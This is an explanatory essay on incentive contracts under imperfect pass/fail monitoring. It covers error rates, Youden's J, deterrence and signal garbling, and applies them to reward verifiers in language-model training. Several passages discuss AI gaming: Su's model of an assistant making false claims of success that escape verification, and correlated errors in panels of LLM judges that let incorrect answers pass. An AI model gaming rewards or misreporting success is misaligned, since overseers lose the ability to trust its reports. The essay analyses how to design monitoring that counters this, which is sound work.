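# Incentive contracts and training rewards under noisy or coarse monitoring

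## Hidden behaviour, noisy signals and coarse signals

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party can pay another to behave in a certain way without being able to watch. The principal sets the payments, and the agent is the party whose behaviour they are meant to steer. For example, a factory owner may want a contractor to follow a slow safety procedure. The procedure takes up the contractor's time, and the owner sees the finished job but not how the contractor did it. Economists call the resulting conflict of interest moral hazard.

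Bengt Holmström (1979) and Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1983) formulated the standard model, and *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) explains it for newcomers. The principal first announces a schedule, which lists a payment for each signal she might receive. The agent then chooses an action and bears its cost. The action affects how likely each signal is, and the principal pays the amount listed for the signal she receives. She cannot see the action, so she can base payments only on signals.

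A monitor is anything that turns behaviour into a signal. *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (2024) gives the examples of a store owner who sends inspectors to check on salespeople and a company that installs activity-monitoring software on employees' computers.

When a principal pays for signals of effort, a more generous schedule can produce less effort. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, an agent can do nothing, work moderately at a cost of 1, or work hard at a cost of 2. Moderate work yields the best outcome half the time, hard work yields it five times in six, and both otherwise yield a middling outcome. If the principal pays 3 for the best outcome and 1 for the middling one, the agent nets 1 from moderate work and only 2/3 from hard work, so he works moderately. If she drops the payment for the middling outcome, he nets 1/2 from either. By the usual convention, an indifferent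 agent does what the principal prefers, so he works hard. His choice depends on the difference in expected pay between actions, and dropping the payment widens the difference between hard and moderate work.

### Two ways for a signal to fall short

A signal is noisy if it can be wrong. Some of the noise is luck, because careful work sometimes turns out badly, and the rest is measurement error. In most older models, the principal sees the outcome of the agent's action, so luck is the only noise. *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem* (2022) studies a principal who gets only a signal related to the action. Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, likewise separates the true outcome from the "performance measure" that the contract can depend on.

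A quantised signal has a different defect from a noisy one: it reports only a few values where the underlying quantity is finer. An electronic gate that records without error whether an employee arrived before nine gives the same report for 9:01 and for noon. Taking more readings reduces noise if the errors are independent, because such errors tend to cancel, but it doesn't help with the gate, which gives the same report for the same arrival every time. Principals accept coarse signals largely because fine ones cost money. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (2018) models monitoring as sorting performance into categories, and in its model the principal buys finer information as data processing gets cheaper.

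Many real monitors have both defects, because they cut a noisy score at a threshold. Take the contractor again, and let compliance with the procedure cost him 10 while deviation costs nothing. An inspector looks over the finished job and gives it a score from 1 to 4, with these probabilities:

| Score | If the contractor complied | If he deviated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
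| 3 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The owner hears only "pass" for a score of 3 or 4 and "fail" for anything lower. A compliant contractor passes with probability 0.8 and a deviating one with probability 0.1. These figures are the running example.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If only a 4 passes, just 2% of deviators get through, but half of all compliant jobs fail. If a 2 is enough, only 5% of compliant jobs fail, but 40% of deviators pass. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) models a court in this way. The court sees a score that tends to be higher for harmful acts than for benign ones, and it sanctions everyone above a cutoff. The state would like to sanction every harmful act and no benign one, but lowering the single cutoff makes sanctions more likely for both. Unless the court sanctions everybody or nobody, it makes both kinds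 of mistake.

### The two error rates and J

Two numbers describe a pass-or-fail monitor when the agent has two actions, one good and one bad. The false pass rate, a, is the probability that bad behaviour passes. The false fail rate, b, is the probability that good behaviour fails. In the example, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2.

Both rates can include luck as well as measurement error. Suppose a compliant contractor produces a sound job with probability 0.875 and a deviating one never does, while the inspector passes 90% of sound jobs and 10% of faulty ones. The compliant contractor then passes with probability 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8 and the deviating one with probability 0.1, the same rates as before. A contractor who cares only about his expected pay is indifferent to whether he failed because of bad luck or the inspector's error.

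The difference between the two pass probabilities measures how well the monitor discriminates:

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

In the example J = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. J is Youden's index, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for medical tests, and it runs from −1 to 1. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with J = 1 as perfect, one with J = 0 as no better than chance, and one with J below 0 as inverted, meaning that bad behaviour passes more often than good. Unlike plain accuracy, J does not depend on how common good behaviour is. If 95% of contractors comply, an inspector who passes everything is right 95% of the time, yet he has a = 1, b = 0 and J = 0, and a schedule tied to his verdicts gives nobody a reason to comply.

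J does not reflect how the errors divide between a and b. A monitor that never rewards a deviator (a = 0, b = 0.3) has the same J as one that never fails a compliant agent (a = 0.3, b = 0).

A verifier is the program that scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning (training by reward). It is also a monitor, because its scores are the signal that determines the model's reward, and that signal can be wrong. For example, a string-matching checker may fail "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2" (Gupta and Joshi, 2026, *Checking the Checkers*). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that language models acting as judges make the opposite mistake and give credit for incorrect solutions.

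The two literatures use "false positive" for opposite events. In machine learning the positive result is a pass, so a false positive for Gupta and Joshi is a reward for an incorrect response. In law the positive result is a finding against someone, so a false positive for Kaplow is a sanction for a benign act. *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence* (Lando and Mungan, 2018) and *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) call convicting an innocent person a type-1 error and acquitting a guilty one a type-2 error. From here on, "false pass" means that bad behaviour passed and "false fail" means that good behaviour failed, whatever the field.

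### Three constraints on a schedule

The agent is paid x after a pass and y after a fail, and his cost of compliance is c. Either payment may be negative, which makes it a penalty. The reward gap is x − y. We assume for now that the agent is risk-neutral, meaning he cares only about his average pay.

The first constraint is incentive compatibility. Compliance must be at least as good for the agent as deviation:

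(1 − b)x + by − c ≥ ax + (1 − a)y

The left side is the compliant agent's expected pay minus his cost, and the right side is the deviator's expected pay. The inequality has the same form with more signals and actions. If q(s | k) is the probability of signal s under action k, t(s) is the payment for that signal and c(k) is the cost of the action, the agent's expected payoff from action k is Σ q(s | k)t(s) − c(k). The intended action must give him at least as high an expected payoff as every other action.

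The second is participation, which economists also call individual rationality. The agent must be willing to take the contract at all, so compliance under it must give him at least what he could get elsewhere, an amount u:

(1 − b)x + by − c ≥ u

"Elsewhere" means different things in different settings. In *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026), it means low effort with no payment, which would make u = 0 for the contractor.

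The third, limited liability, puts a floor L under every payment:

x ≥ L and y ≥ L

The floor on payments is usually zero, as in Dütting and colleagues' work, so money flows only from principal to agent. It represents an agent who has no wealth to forfeit or whose wealth the law protects.

Four schedules for the contractor, with u = 0 and L = 0, show how the constraints come apart.

| Pay after pass / fail | Worth of complying | Worth of deviating | Result |
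|---|---|---|---|
| 14 / 0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Not incentive-compatible |
| 20 / 0 | 6 | 2 | Meets all three constraints |
| 15 / −5 | 1 | −3 | Breaks limited liability |
| 5 / −15 | −9 | −13 | Breaks participation and limited liability |

The first row shows the mistake that is easiest to make in practice. The bonus of 14 is well above the cost of 10, and a contractor who complies comes out ahead on average, but he does slightly better by deviating and hoping for a false pass. The other three rows all have a reward gap of 20, so they give the same incentive of 4 in favour of compliance, although they differ in who pays for it. In the last row, complying is still better than deviating, but the contractor would refuse the job.

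If payments cannot fall below zero and some action costs the agent nothing, the agent can always secure a payoff of at least zero. Any incentive-compatible schedule therefore satisfies the participation constraint when u = 0, leaving the principal with two constraints instead of three.

All of this relies on the strong assumption that she knows a, b and c. Dütting and colleagues list two related drawbacks of optimal contracts in general: they require exact knowledge of probabilities and costs, and they are sensitive to small changes in them.

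### When one signal is a degraded version of another

The owner could have asked for the full score instead of a pass or a fail. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out what it means for one source of information to be better than another for every purpose. The central idea is garbling. Signal Q is a garbling of signal P if someone who sees only P can produce Q from it by a fixed rule, possibly with some randomisation. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) gives the formal definition, which requires the signal produced by the rule to have the same distribution as Q in every state of the world, even though the rule uses only P. Blackwell's theorem is that Q is a garbling of P exactly when every decision maker, whatever their aims, does at least as well with P as with Q.

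A pass/fail result is a garbling of the inspector's score, produced without randomness by writing "fail" for 1 or 2 and "pass" for 3 or 4. The score cannot be reproduced from the pass/fail result. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a signal is from a compliant contractor than from a deviator. It is 25 for a score of 4 (0.50 against 0.02) and 3.75 for a score of 3. A pass combines these two scores and has a ratio of 8. Any signal that a clerk could generate from passes and fails, even by flipping coins, has a ratio of at most 8, so he cannot recreate the 4. Similarly, Liu (2026) argues in *Blackwell Boundaries* that the owner of a rich monitoring log can deliberately degrade it, but a poor log may not support every policy that the rich one did.

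Added noise is also a garbling. Suppose the clerk who records the verdicts reverses one in ten at random. Compliant contractors now pass with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and deviators with probability 0.18, so J falls from 0.7 to 0.56. The new J is the original 0.7 times the clerk's own J of 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, because J values multiply when pass-or-fail signals are passed down a chain in this way.

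The theorem applies directly to contracts. As Xia recounts, Grossman and Hart showed that a signal that is better in Blackwell's sense is at least as good for a principal facing moral hazard, provided the agent's cost is separable from his utility from money. This condition matters because, in an example Frøystein Gjesdal gave in 1982, the action changes the agent's attitude to risk, and adding pure noise to the contract can help.

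*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that when there are two states to tell apart, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error. Even then, many pairs of signals cannot be ranked. Xia describes a firm that wants a worker to produce the outcome "right" rather than "left" but cannot see which occurred. The richest of its three performance measures indicates one outcome and shows whether the evidence is strong (correct 80% of the time) or weak (correct 60% of the time), with each equally common. If the firm ignores the strength, it gets a two-valued signal that is correct 70% of the time. If it keeps the strong evidence and replaces the weak with "no information", it gets a three-valued signal that is blank half the time and otherwise correct 80% of the time. Both are garblings of the richest measure, but neither is a garbling of the other.

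The choice between the two signals depends on how much the firm can pay at once. To induce full effort in Xia's example, the worker's expected pay must be 2 higher when the outcome is "right". If the worker is risk-neutral and payments cannot be negative, the two-valued signal requires a bonus of 5 for a "right" signal, and the firm expects to pay 3.50. With the three-valued signal the bonus must be about 6.67, but the firm pays it less often and expects to pay 2.67. A firm that can pay at most 5 would have to use the two-valued signal, despite its higher expected cost.

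## How large the reward gap must be when the monitor says only pass or fail

The three schedules that made compliance worthwhile for the contractor all had a reward gap of 20, which is more than the owner needs. To find the smallest gap x − y that works, collect the payments on one side of the incentive constraint:

(1 − a − b)(x − y) ≥ c

x − y ≥ c / J

The last step divides by J = 1 − a − b, so it holds only if J is positive. For the contractor, compliance raises the chance of passing by 0.7, so each unit of gap adds 0.7 to his expected reward for complying. To cover his cost of 10, the gap must be at least 10 / 0.7 = 14.29. The bonus of 14 in the earlier table failed because it added only 9.8.

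With a gap of 14.29, the contractor deviates if the inspector is even slightly worse than the owner believes. A gap of 20 keeps him compliant until J falls to 0.5, but if she pays it as a bonus, it costs her an average of 16 per job instead of 11.43. An owner who is unsure of the error rates has to decide whether that protection is worth the extra cost.

### Weak, useless and inverted monitors

The required gap grows quickly as the monitor gets worse, from 20 at J = 0.5 to 100 at J = 0.1 and 1,000 at J = 0.01. Mistakes about J also matter more when J is small. If the owner thinks J is 0.7 and it is really 0.65, she needs a gap of 15.38 instead of 14.29, but if she thinks it is 0.1 and it is really 0.05, she needs 200 instead of 100.

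At J = 0, the left side of the constraint is zero whatever the owner pays, so no payment schedule can make the contractor comply. When J is negative, she can make him comply by paying more after a fail than after a pass. Suppose the safety procedure leaves marks that the inspector mistakes for damage, so that compliant jobs pass 10% of the time and deviating ones 80%. J is then −0.7, and dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the owner must pay at least 14.29 more after a fail than after a pass. An inverted monitor is therefore as useful as one with positive J to a principal who knows that it is inverted. If she doesn't know, every increase in the bonus for passing makes deviation more attractive.

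The gap often has a cap, such as a legal limit on fines or the owner's budget. If the largest gap she can offer is G, she needs J ≥ c / G. With a cap of 12, J must be at least 0.83, so the inspector's 0.7 is not enough. She can look for a better inspector or a procedure that costs the contractor no more than 0.7 × 12 = 8.4. Offering the full 12 anyway would waste money, because the contractor would deviate and still collect it one time in ten.

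A single contractor complies if the condition holds and doesn't otherwise. With many contractors whose costs differ, those with costs up to 8.4 comply under the cap and the others don't, so a small fall in J reduces compliance rather than ending it. Most applications to crime are of this second kind, since people differ in what they stand to gain from an offence.

### Becker's model as the case without false fails

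The economic theory of deterrence began with a simpler version of the problem. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, asked how large punishments should be, what form they should take, and how much a society should spend on police and courts, which affects the probability of catching and convicting offenders. According to Rizzolli and Stanca, John Harris first added wrongful convictions to the model in a 1970 paper.

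In this notation, Becker's case is b = 0. J is then 1 − a, the probability that an offender is convicted, and the penalty must be at least the gain from the offence divided by that probability. If the inspector never failed a compliant job, the contractor's gap would have to be 10 / 0.9 = 11.11. A larger penalty can make up for a lower chance of detection. If the probability of catching a deviator halves to 0.45, doubling the penalty to 22.22 keeps the deterrent the same.

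False fails make the exchange worse. Keep b at 0.2 and let the probability of catching a deviator fall from 0.9 to 0.45. J falls from 0.7 to 0.25, and the required penalty rises from 14.29 to 40, nearly three times as much. The compliant contractor's risk of a penalty has stayed the same while the deviator's has halved, so much less of any penalty counts against deviation. (If the owner instead inspects fewer jobs, both risks fall together; how often to inspect is the subject of a later section.)

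### A fine or a bonus

The condition sets the difference between the two payments but not their level. Suppose the contractor can pay a fine. The owner gives him a base wage for every job and takes back 14.29 if the job fails. The inspector wrongly fails one in five compliant jobs, so a compliant contractor expects to lose 2.86 per job in fines on top of his cost of 10. He accepts the work if the base wage is at least 12.86. The owner pays 12.86 and recovers 2.86 on average, so her expected cost is 10, the same as the contractor's cost of complying.

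Under this arrangement, a contractor who fails owes a penalty of 14.29 but earns a wage of only 12.86, so he loses 1.43. If limited liability prevents his pay from falling below zero, the owner cannot collect that 1.43. Her cheapest option is then to pay a bonus of 14.29 after a pass and nothing after a fail. A compliant contractor passes 80% of the time, so she now expects to pay him 11.43.

The extra 1.43 has a simple formula. Expected pay under the bonus is (1 − b)c / J, and subtracting the cost of compliance leaves

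(1 − b)c / J − c = ca / J

A contractor who does no work also expects to earn this amount, since he has probability a of collecting the bonus c / J. He can always get that much without working, so the owner must leave him at least as much for doing the work. Economists call this surplus a rent.

The formula shows that the owner's average payment can differ between two monitors with the same J. With a = 0 and b = 0.3, the bonus is 14.29 and a compliant contractor earns it 70% of the time, so the owner pays 10 on average. With a = 0.3 and b = 0, the bonus is still 14.29, but a compliant contractor always earns it, so the owner pays 4.29 more. For a given J, an owner who cannot impose fines should therefore prefer the stricter monitor, which has the lower a.

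In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) derives the same kind of bonus for an AI assistant rewarded for successes that its operator has verified. Effort raises the assistant's chance of success by Δ, the operator's verification has strength s, and the smallest bonus that induces effort is c / (sΔ), so sΔ corresponds to J. If s halves, the bonus doubles, but the assistant earns it half as often, so expected pay stays the same. With the contractor's success rates of 0.1 without effort and 0.8 with it, expected pay is 11.43 both under full verification and at half strength, where the bonus is 28.57.

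Verification still matters in Su's model because the operator never pays a bonus larger than the task is worth to her. For a task worth 20, she would pay a bonus of 14.29 but not one of 28.57. Su calls this cap on the operator's payment "limited liability", a term that usually means a minimum on what the agent receives. The two limits have different effects, for example when the operator can buy a second check.

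### Two independent checks

Suppose the owner hires a second inspector with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first's. She could pay the bonus if at least one inspector passes the job, or only if both do. If one pass is enough, a compliant contractor misses the bonus only when both inspectors fail him, so he earns it with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. A deviator earns it with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. If both must pass the job, a compliant contractor earns the bonus with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a deviator earns it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

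| Bonus paid if | Complier earns it | Deviator earns it | J | Smallest bonus | Extra pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only check passes | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 14.29 | 1.43 |
| At least one of two passes | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 12.99 | 2.47 |
| Both pass | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 15.87 | 0.16 |

The best rule depends on which limit applies. An owner who can pay at most 13 needs the lenient rule, because it is the only one that gets compliance for that bonus. An owner who can pay 16 but cannot collect fines does best with the strict rule, which lowers her expected payment to 10.16. That is 1.27 less per job than with a single check, so a second inspection is worth buying if it costs less than 1.27. If the contractor can pay fines and the gap is not capped, all three rules cost her 10 before inspection fees, so she gains nothing by paying for a second inspection.

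The strict rule uses twice the evidence of a single check but has a lower J, because it cuts the false-pass rate by 0.09 and raises the false-fail rate by 0.16. For two independent checks with the same error rates, the lenient rule gives J × (1 + b − a) and the strict rule gives J × (1 + a − b). Unless a and b are equal, one rule raises J and the other lowers it. The lenient rule does better here because the inspector's false fails are more common than his false passes. If he erred mostly by passing bad work, the strict rule would have both the higher J and the lower extra pay.

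### Checks that make the same mistakes

The strict rule's false pass rate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Su applies the same multiplication to any number of "verification channels". If channel k catches a false claim of success with probability s_k, independently of the others, a false claim escapes all K channels with probability (1 − s_1)(1 − s_2)…(1 − s_K). Three channels that each miss 10% of false claims would together miss one in a thousand. Su presents the product as an upper bound on the "gaming rate", the share of claimed successes that are false.

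Even if the channels are independent, the product in the bound is only the chance that a given false claim gets through. The share of accepted claims that are false also depends on how many false claims the agent makes. If nine claims in ten are false and 1% of those escape, about 8% of the accepted claims are false. The theorem also leaves out false fails, which become more likely as channels are added. If five inspectors like the contractor's all had to pass the job, a compliant contractor would pass only 33% of the time, and the smallest bonus would be about 30.

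Independence is the weakest assumption, at least when the checks are language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence.

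Kohli summarises the dependence as an effective number of votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 9 and ρ = 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%.

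Some of these shared errors may be cases where the human majority label is debatable. That can't explain most of the result, because the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes on the pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. The three most strongly correlated pairs of judges each combined models from different families, and a panel restricted to the best model from each family had only 1.93 effective votes.

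More accurate models don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from a benchmark for judges. Each model picked the better answer 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the formula above, the three models were equivalent to 1.41 independent votes.

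Mixing strong and weak models made their errors more independent. Six frontier models gave 1.88 effective votes, and adding five small open-weight models raised this to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. The effective number of votes measures how much the errors overlap, and adding judges that are often wrong can reduce that overlap. Hossain and colleagues therefore caution that the number does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

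Correlated errors also reduce the owner's saving from a second inspection. Suppose the two inspectors' errors have a correlation of 0.4, close to Kohli's average, for both compliant and deviating jobs. A deviator then passes both checks with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.046, instead of 0.01, and a compliant contractor passes both with probability 0.704. J is 0.658, the smallest bonus is 15.20, and the extra pay is 0.70, more than four times as much as with independent checks. The second inspection therefore saves the owner 0.73 per job instead of 1.27.

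The lenient rule also performs more like a single check, as J falls from 0.77 to 0.742 and the smallest bonus that works rises to 13.48. An owner with a cap of 13 who assumed the inspectors' errors were independent would therefore offer a bonus that is too small. She can avoid this mistake by having both inspectors check jobs whose quality she already knows and measuring the error rates of their combined verdict, instead of calculating them from each inspector's record.

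### Do false passes and false fails weaken deterrence equally?

Since J = 1 − a − b, the required gap rises by the same amount whichever error rate increases. If either rises by 0.1, the contractor's J falls to 0.6 and the required gap rises to 16.67. According to Rizzolli and Stanca, a 1986 paper by Ivan Png made the corresponding claim about crime, that convicting one more innocent person harms deterrence as much as acquitting one more guilty person. This is because wrongful acquittals make crime more attractive and wrongful convictions make obeying the law less so. Rizzolli and Stanca's condition for deterrence is the one derived above, with the gain from crime in place of the cost of compliance.

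Equal increases in the false-pass and false-fail rates widen the required gap equally, but they don't add equally to what the contractor is paid. Under limited liability, raising the false-pass rate by 0.1 increases the contractor's extra pay from 1.43 to 3.33, while raising the false-fail rate by 0.1 increases it only to 1.67. Gupta and Joshi report that false passes also do more damage than false fails in language model training at the same J, as a later section explains. In criminal law, Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) give a separate reason to worry more about false fails, which are wrongful convictions. Punishment is expensive, and a wrongful conviction adds that expense while a wrongful acquittal avoids it.

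Henrik Lando objected in 2006 that some wrongful convictions do not weaken deterrence. If the police arrest the wrong man for a burglary, they have made a mistake about identity. A person may run much the same risk of such an arrest whether or not he commits crimes himself, so the risk cancels out when he compares obeying the law with breaking it. The inspector's false fails are different, because he mistakes a compliant job for a deviating one, and the contractor is exposed to that error only if he complies. So b should include only the penalties that a person could have escaped by misbehaving.

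Risk aversion upsets the equality in the other direction, making false fails weaken deterrence more than false passes do. An innocent person who pays a fine has no proceeds from a crime, so he is poorer than a guilty person who pays the same fine. Money matters more to a risk-averse person the less he has, so the fine hurts the innocent person more. Rizzolli and Stanca give two further reasons to expect false fails to matter more. People may feel losses more keenly than gains, and they may resent a rule that punishes them for obeying it.

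They tested these predictions with students in Milan. Each student decided whether to take €10 from an anonymous partner. A student who stole kept the money but faced a €10 fine, and one who didn't steal could be fined €10 by mistake. In the first study, 48 students made the decision under several combinations of error rates. With no errors, 29.2% stole. The share was 81.3% with a false pass rate of 0.5, 86.5% with a false fail rate of 0.5, and 77.1% with both rates at 0.25.

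Both errors clearly weakened deterrence, while the difference between them was small and only marginally significant. The second study had 144 new students, each of whom made a single decision under one of four conditions:

| Student's starting money | False pass rate | False fail rate | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | 0.5 | 0 | 75.0% |
| €10 | 0 | 0.5 | 91.7% |
| €0 | 0.5 | 0 | 94.4% |
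| €20 | 0 | 0.5 | 77.8% |

Among students who started with €10, false fails led to significantly more theft than false passes. The conditions with other starting amounts help explain why. A student who starts with €10 ends up with €10 or €20 under false passes, but with nothing or €10 under false fails. Stealing raises the expected amount by €5 in both cases, but that matters more to someone who might otherwise leave with nothing. For instance, if a student's satisfaction grows with the square root of his money, the temptation to steal is 2.4 times as strong under false fails.

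Changing the starting money swaps the two ranges of possible amounts, and the theft rates swapped too. More than 90% of students stole when the possible amounts were €0 and €10, and 75–78% stole when they were €10 and €20, whichever error they faced. After accounting for this, Rizzolli and Stanca found no significant difference between the effects of the two errors. Ordinary risk aversion was enough to explain the results, and they found no sign that the students were especially averse to losses or to wrongful punishment itself. However, the students chose in private and learned the outcomes only at the end, so the experiment could not detect any effect of public shame.

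The design also limits what we can learn from the theft rates about the required gap. The fine was always €10, the same as the gain from stealing. That is just enough to deter a risk-neutral thief when J = 1, but J was 0.5 in every condition with errors, so deterrence required a fine of €20. Stealing was therefore more profitable than not stealing in those conditions, and with theft rates between 75% and 94%, there was little room for one type of error to increase theft more than the other. A sharper test would be to keep the errors, raise the fine to €20, and see whether theft falls back to about 29%.

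## Schedules that use the full score, and rare severe penalties

A score of 1 is much stronger evidence of deviation than a score of 2, but an owner who is told only "fail" has to pay the same for both. Suppose she now sees the score and can set a payment for each value. If the contractor is risk-neutral and can pay fines, the extra detail doesn't help her, because she can already get compliance at an expected cost of 10. It becomes useful when he is risk-averse, because he then values an uncertain income at less than its average, and she has to compensate him for the risk that any reward gap creates.

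### Pay follows the likelihood ratio

Let u(w) be the satisfaction the agent gets from pay w. Since he is risk-averse, it rises ever more slowly as w grows. The cost of compliance is now in units of satisfaction, and f(s | comply) and f(s | deviate) are the probabilities of score s under the two actions (densities, if the score is continuous). Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, derived a condition that describes the principal's best schedule. With a risk-neutral principal and two actions, it takes a form that Stole (1993) gives in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*:

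1/u′(w(s)) = λ + μ(1 − f(s | deviate) / f(s | comply))

The left side, 1/u′(w(s)), is what the principal pays for one more unit of satisfaction after score s, because an extra unit of money brings u′(w(s)) units of satisfaction.

The right side is what that unit is worth to her. The unit makes the job more attractive, and λ is the amount she would save if the agent would accept the job for one unit less. The unit also affects his incentives, because he receives it with probability f(s | comply) if he complies and f(s | deviate) if he deviates. The reward for complying therefore grows by the difference. Dividing that difference by f(s | comply), the probability that she has to pay, gives the expression in brackets. The multiplier μ is the amount she would save if the reward for complying could be one unit smaller.

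To see the condition at work, let the contractor's satisfaction be 10√w. Compliance costs him 10 units, and he can get 40 units elsewhere. If the owner could watch him, she would pay him 25 for complying, which gives him 50 units before the cost. Since she can't, she does best with these payments, for which λ = 1 and μ is about 0.029:

| Score | f(s given deviate) / f(s given comply) | Payment |
|---|---|---|
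| 1 | 12 | 11.48 |
| 2 | 2 | 23.56 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 26.09 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 26.43 |

Moving from a score of 1 to 2 adds 12.08 to the contractor's pay, while moving from 3 to 4 adds only 0.34. The fraction, which is the inverse of the likelihood ratio used earlier, cannot fall below zero, so even perfect evidence of compliance raises the bracket only to 1, while evidence of deviation can lower it without limit. The owner pays 25.15 on average, of which 0.15 is the cost of the contractor's risk. With only a pass or a fail, she would pay 27.94 for a pass and 14.88 for a fail, or 25.33 on average.

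Higher scores earn more here only because they are stronger evidence of compliance. Economists say that a score has the monotone likelihood ratio property when a higher value is always better evidence of effort. Stole gives an example in which output lacks this property. High effort produces low, middling and high output with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and low effort produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Middling output is four times as likely under low effort as under high effort, whereas low output is only 1.25 times as likely. The best schedule therefore pays least for middling output. But an agent who could secretly destroy output would then turn a middling result into a low one, so the principal might have to give up that schedule.

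### Which further signals are worth using

According to the informativeness principle, a second signal should affect pay only if it changes the likelihood ratio, given what the principal already knows. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) said that any signal informative about the agent's action is valuable and that all others should be left out.

A second inspector whose errors are independent of the first's meets the test. A pass from the first inspector alone has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of compliance. The ratio rises to 64 if the second inspector also passes the job and drops to 1.8 if he fails it. A second inspector who copies the first report leaves the ratio at 8.

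The principle also explains why a contract may pay different amounts for the same result. In Holmström's example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run, but the machine can also stop because of a part he doesn't control. An owner who can tell which part failed should pay him more for the same running time if it was the part outside his control. If a natural disaster destroys a crop, the size of the harvest provides no evidence about the farm workers' effort, so their pay shouldn't depend on the harvest.

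Holmström showed that even a very noisy signal is worth including in a contract if it is informative and costs nothing to obtain and use. When the principal ties a very small part of pay to the signal, the gain in incentives is proportional to the size of that part, while the cost of the added risk is proportional to its square. The gain therefore exceeds the cost if the part is small enough. Tying pay to an uninformative signal, such as a coin toss, adds risk without improving incentives.

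The principle does not measure how much a signal is worth, and a weak signal may not justify a more complicated contract. Limits on pay also weaken the principle. If output is so low that the agent gets the minimum pay whatever a second signal shows, the principal has no use for that signal. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb find that when pay has both a floor and a ceiling and the likelihood ratio is monotone, the principal will pay more for information at intermediate levels of output.

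### Why garbling raises the cost

*An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Grossman and Hart, 1983) turned the search for the cheapest schedule into a convex programming problem, which standard methods can solve. The principal chooses how satisfied the agent will be after each signal, rather than how much to pay him, which makes all the constraints linear.

Thinking in terms of satisfaction also shows why their result on garbled signals holds. If the clerk reverses one verdict in ten, a contractor whose job passes inspection faces a lottery, with a 90% chance of the payment for a pass and a 10% chance of the payment for a fail. An owner who sees the original verdict can replace this lottery with a sure payment that gives the contractor the same expected satisfaction, and can do the same after a fail. The contractor's expected satisfaction from each action stays the same, so he still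 complies. Because he is risk-averse, each sure payment is smaller than the average payment from the lottery it replaces.

The same argument works for any garbling, as long as the agent's dislike of effort is separate from his satisfaction from money. In the example, the cheapest schedule costs the owner an average of 25.15 with the full score, 25.33 with only a pass or fail verdict, and 25.61 with the clerk's altered verdicts.

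### Mirrlees's severe penalties

When a signal can occur only if the agent deviated, the principal can attach a large penalty to it and pay a fixed wage otherwise. A compliant agent never pays the penalty and bears no risk, so the principal does as well as if she could watch the agent directly. James Mirrlees observed in the 1970s that the principal can come very close to this result even when no signal is conclusive, provided that some signals are nearly conclusive.

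Suppose the score is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 1 if the contractor complies and 0 if he deviates. A score s is then exp(0.5 − s) times as likely under deviation as under compliance. A score of 0.5 is equally likely under both, while a score of −2 is about 12 times as likely under deviation. The ratio grows without limit as the score falls.

The owner pays a fixed wage and imposes a penalty if the score is below a cut-off. As with pass or fail, the smallest penalty that deters deviation is 10 / J. Both the penalty and the 10 are in units of satisfaction.

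| Cut-off | Complier falls below | Deviator falls below | Penalty needed | Expected penalty for a complier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 26 | 8.1 |
| −1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 74 | 1.7 |
| −2 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 467 | 0.6 |

The cut-off of 0.5 has the highest J of any, 0.38, and so needs the smallest penalty. Moving it to −2 cuts J to 0.02, yet the compliant contractor's expected penalty falls by more than nine-tenths. If R is the deviator's probability of a penalty divided by the complier's, the complier's expected penalty is

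c / (R − 1)

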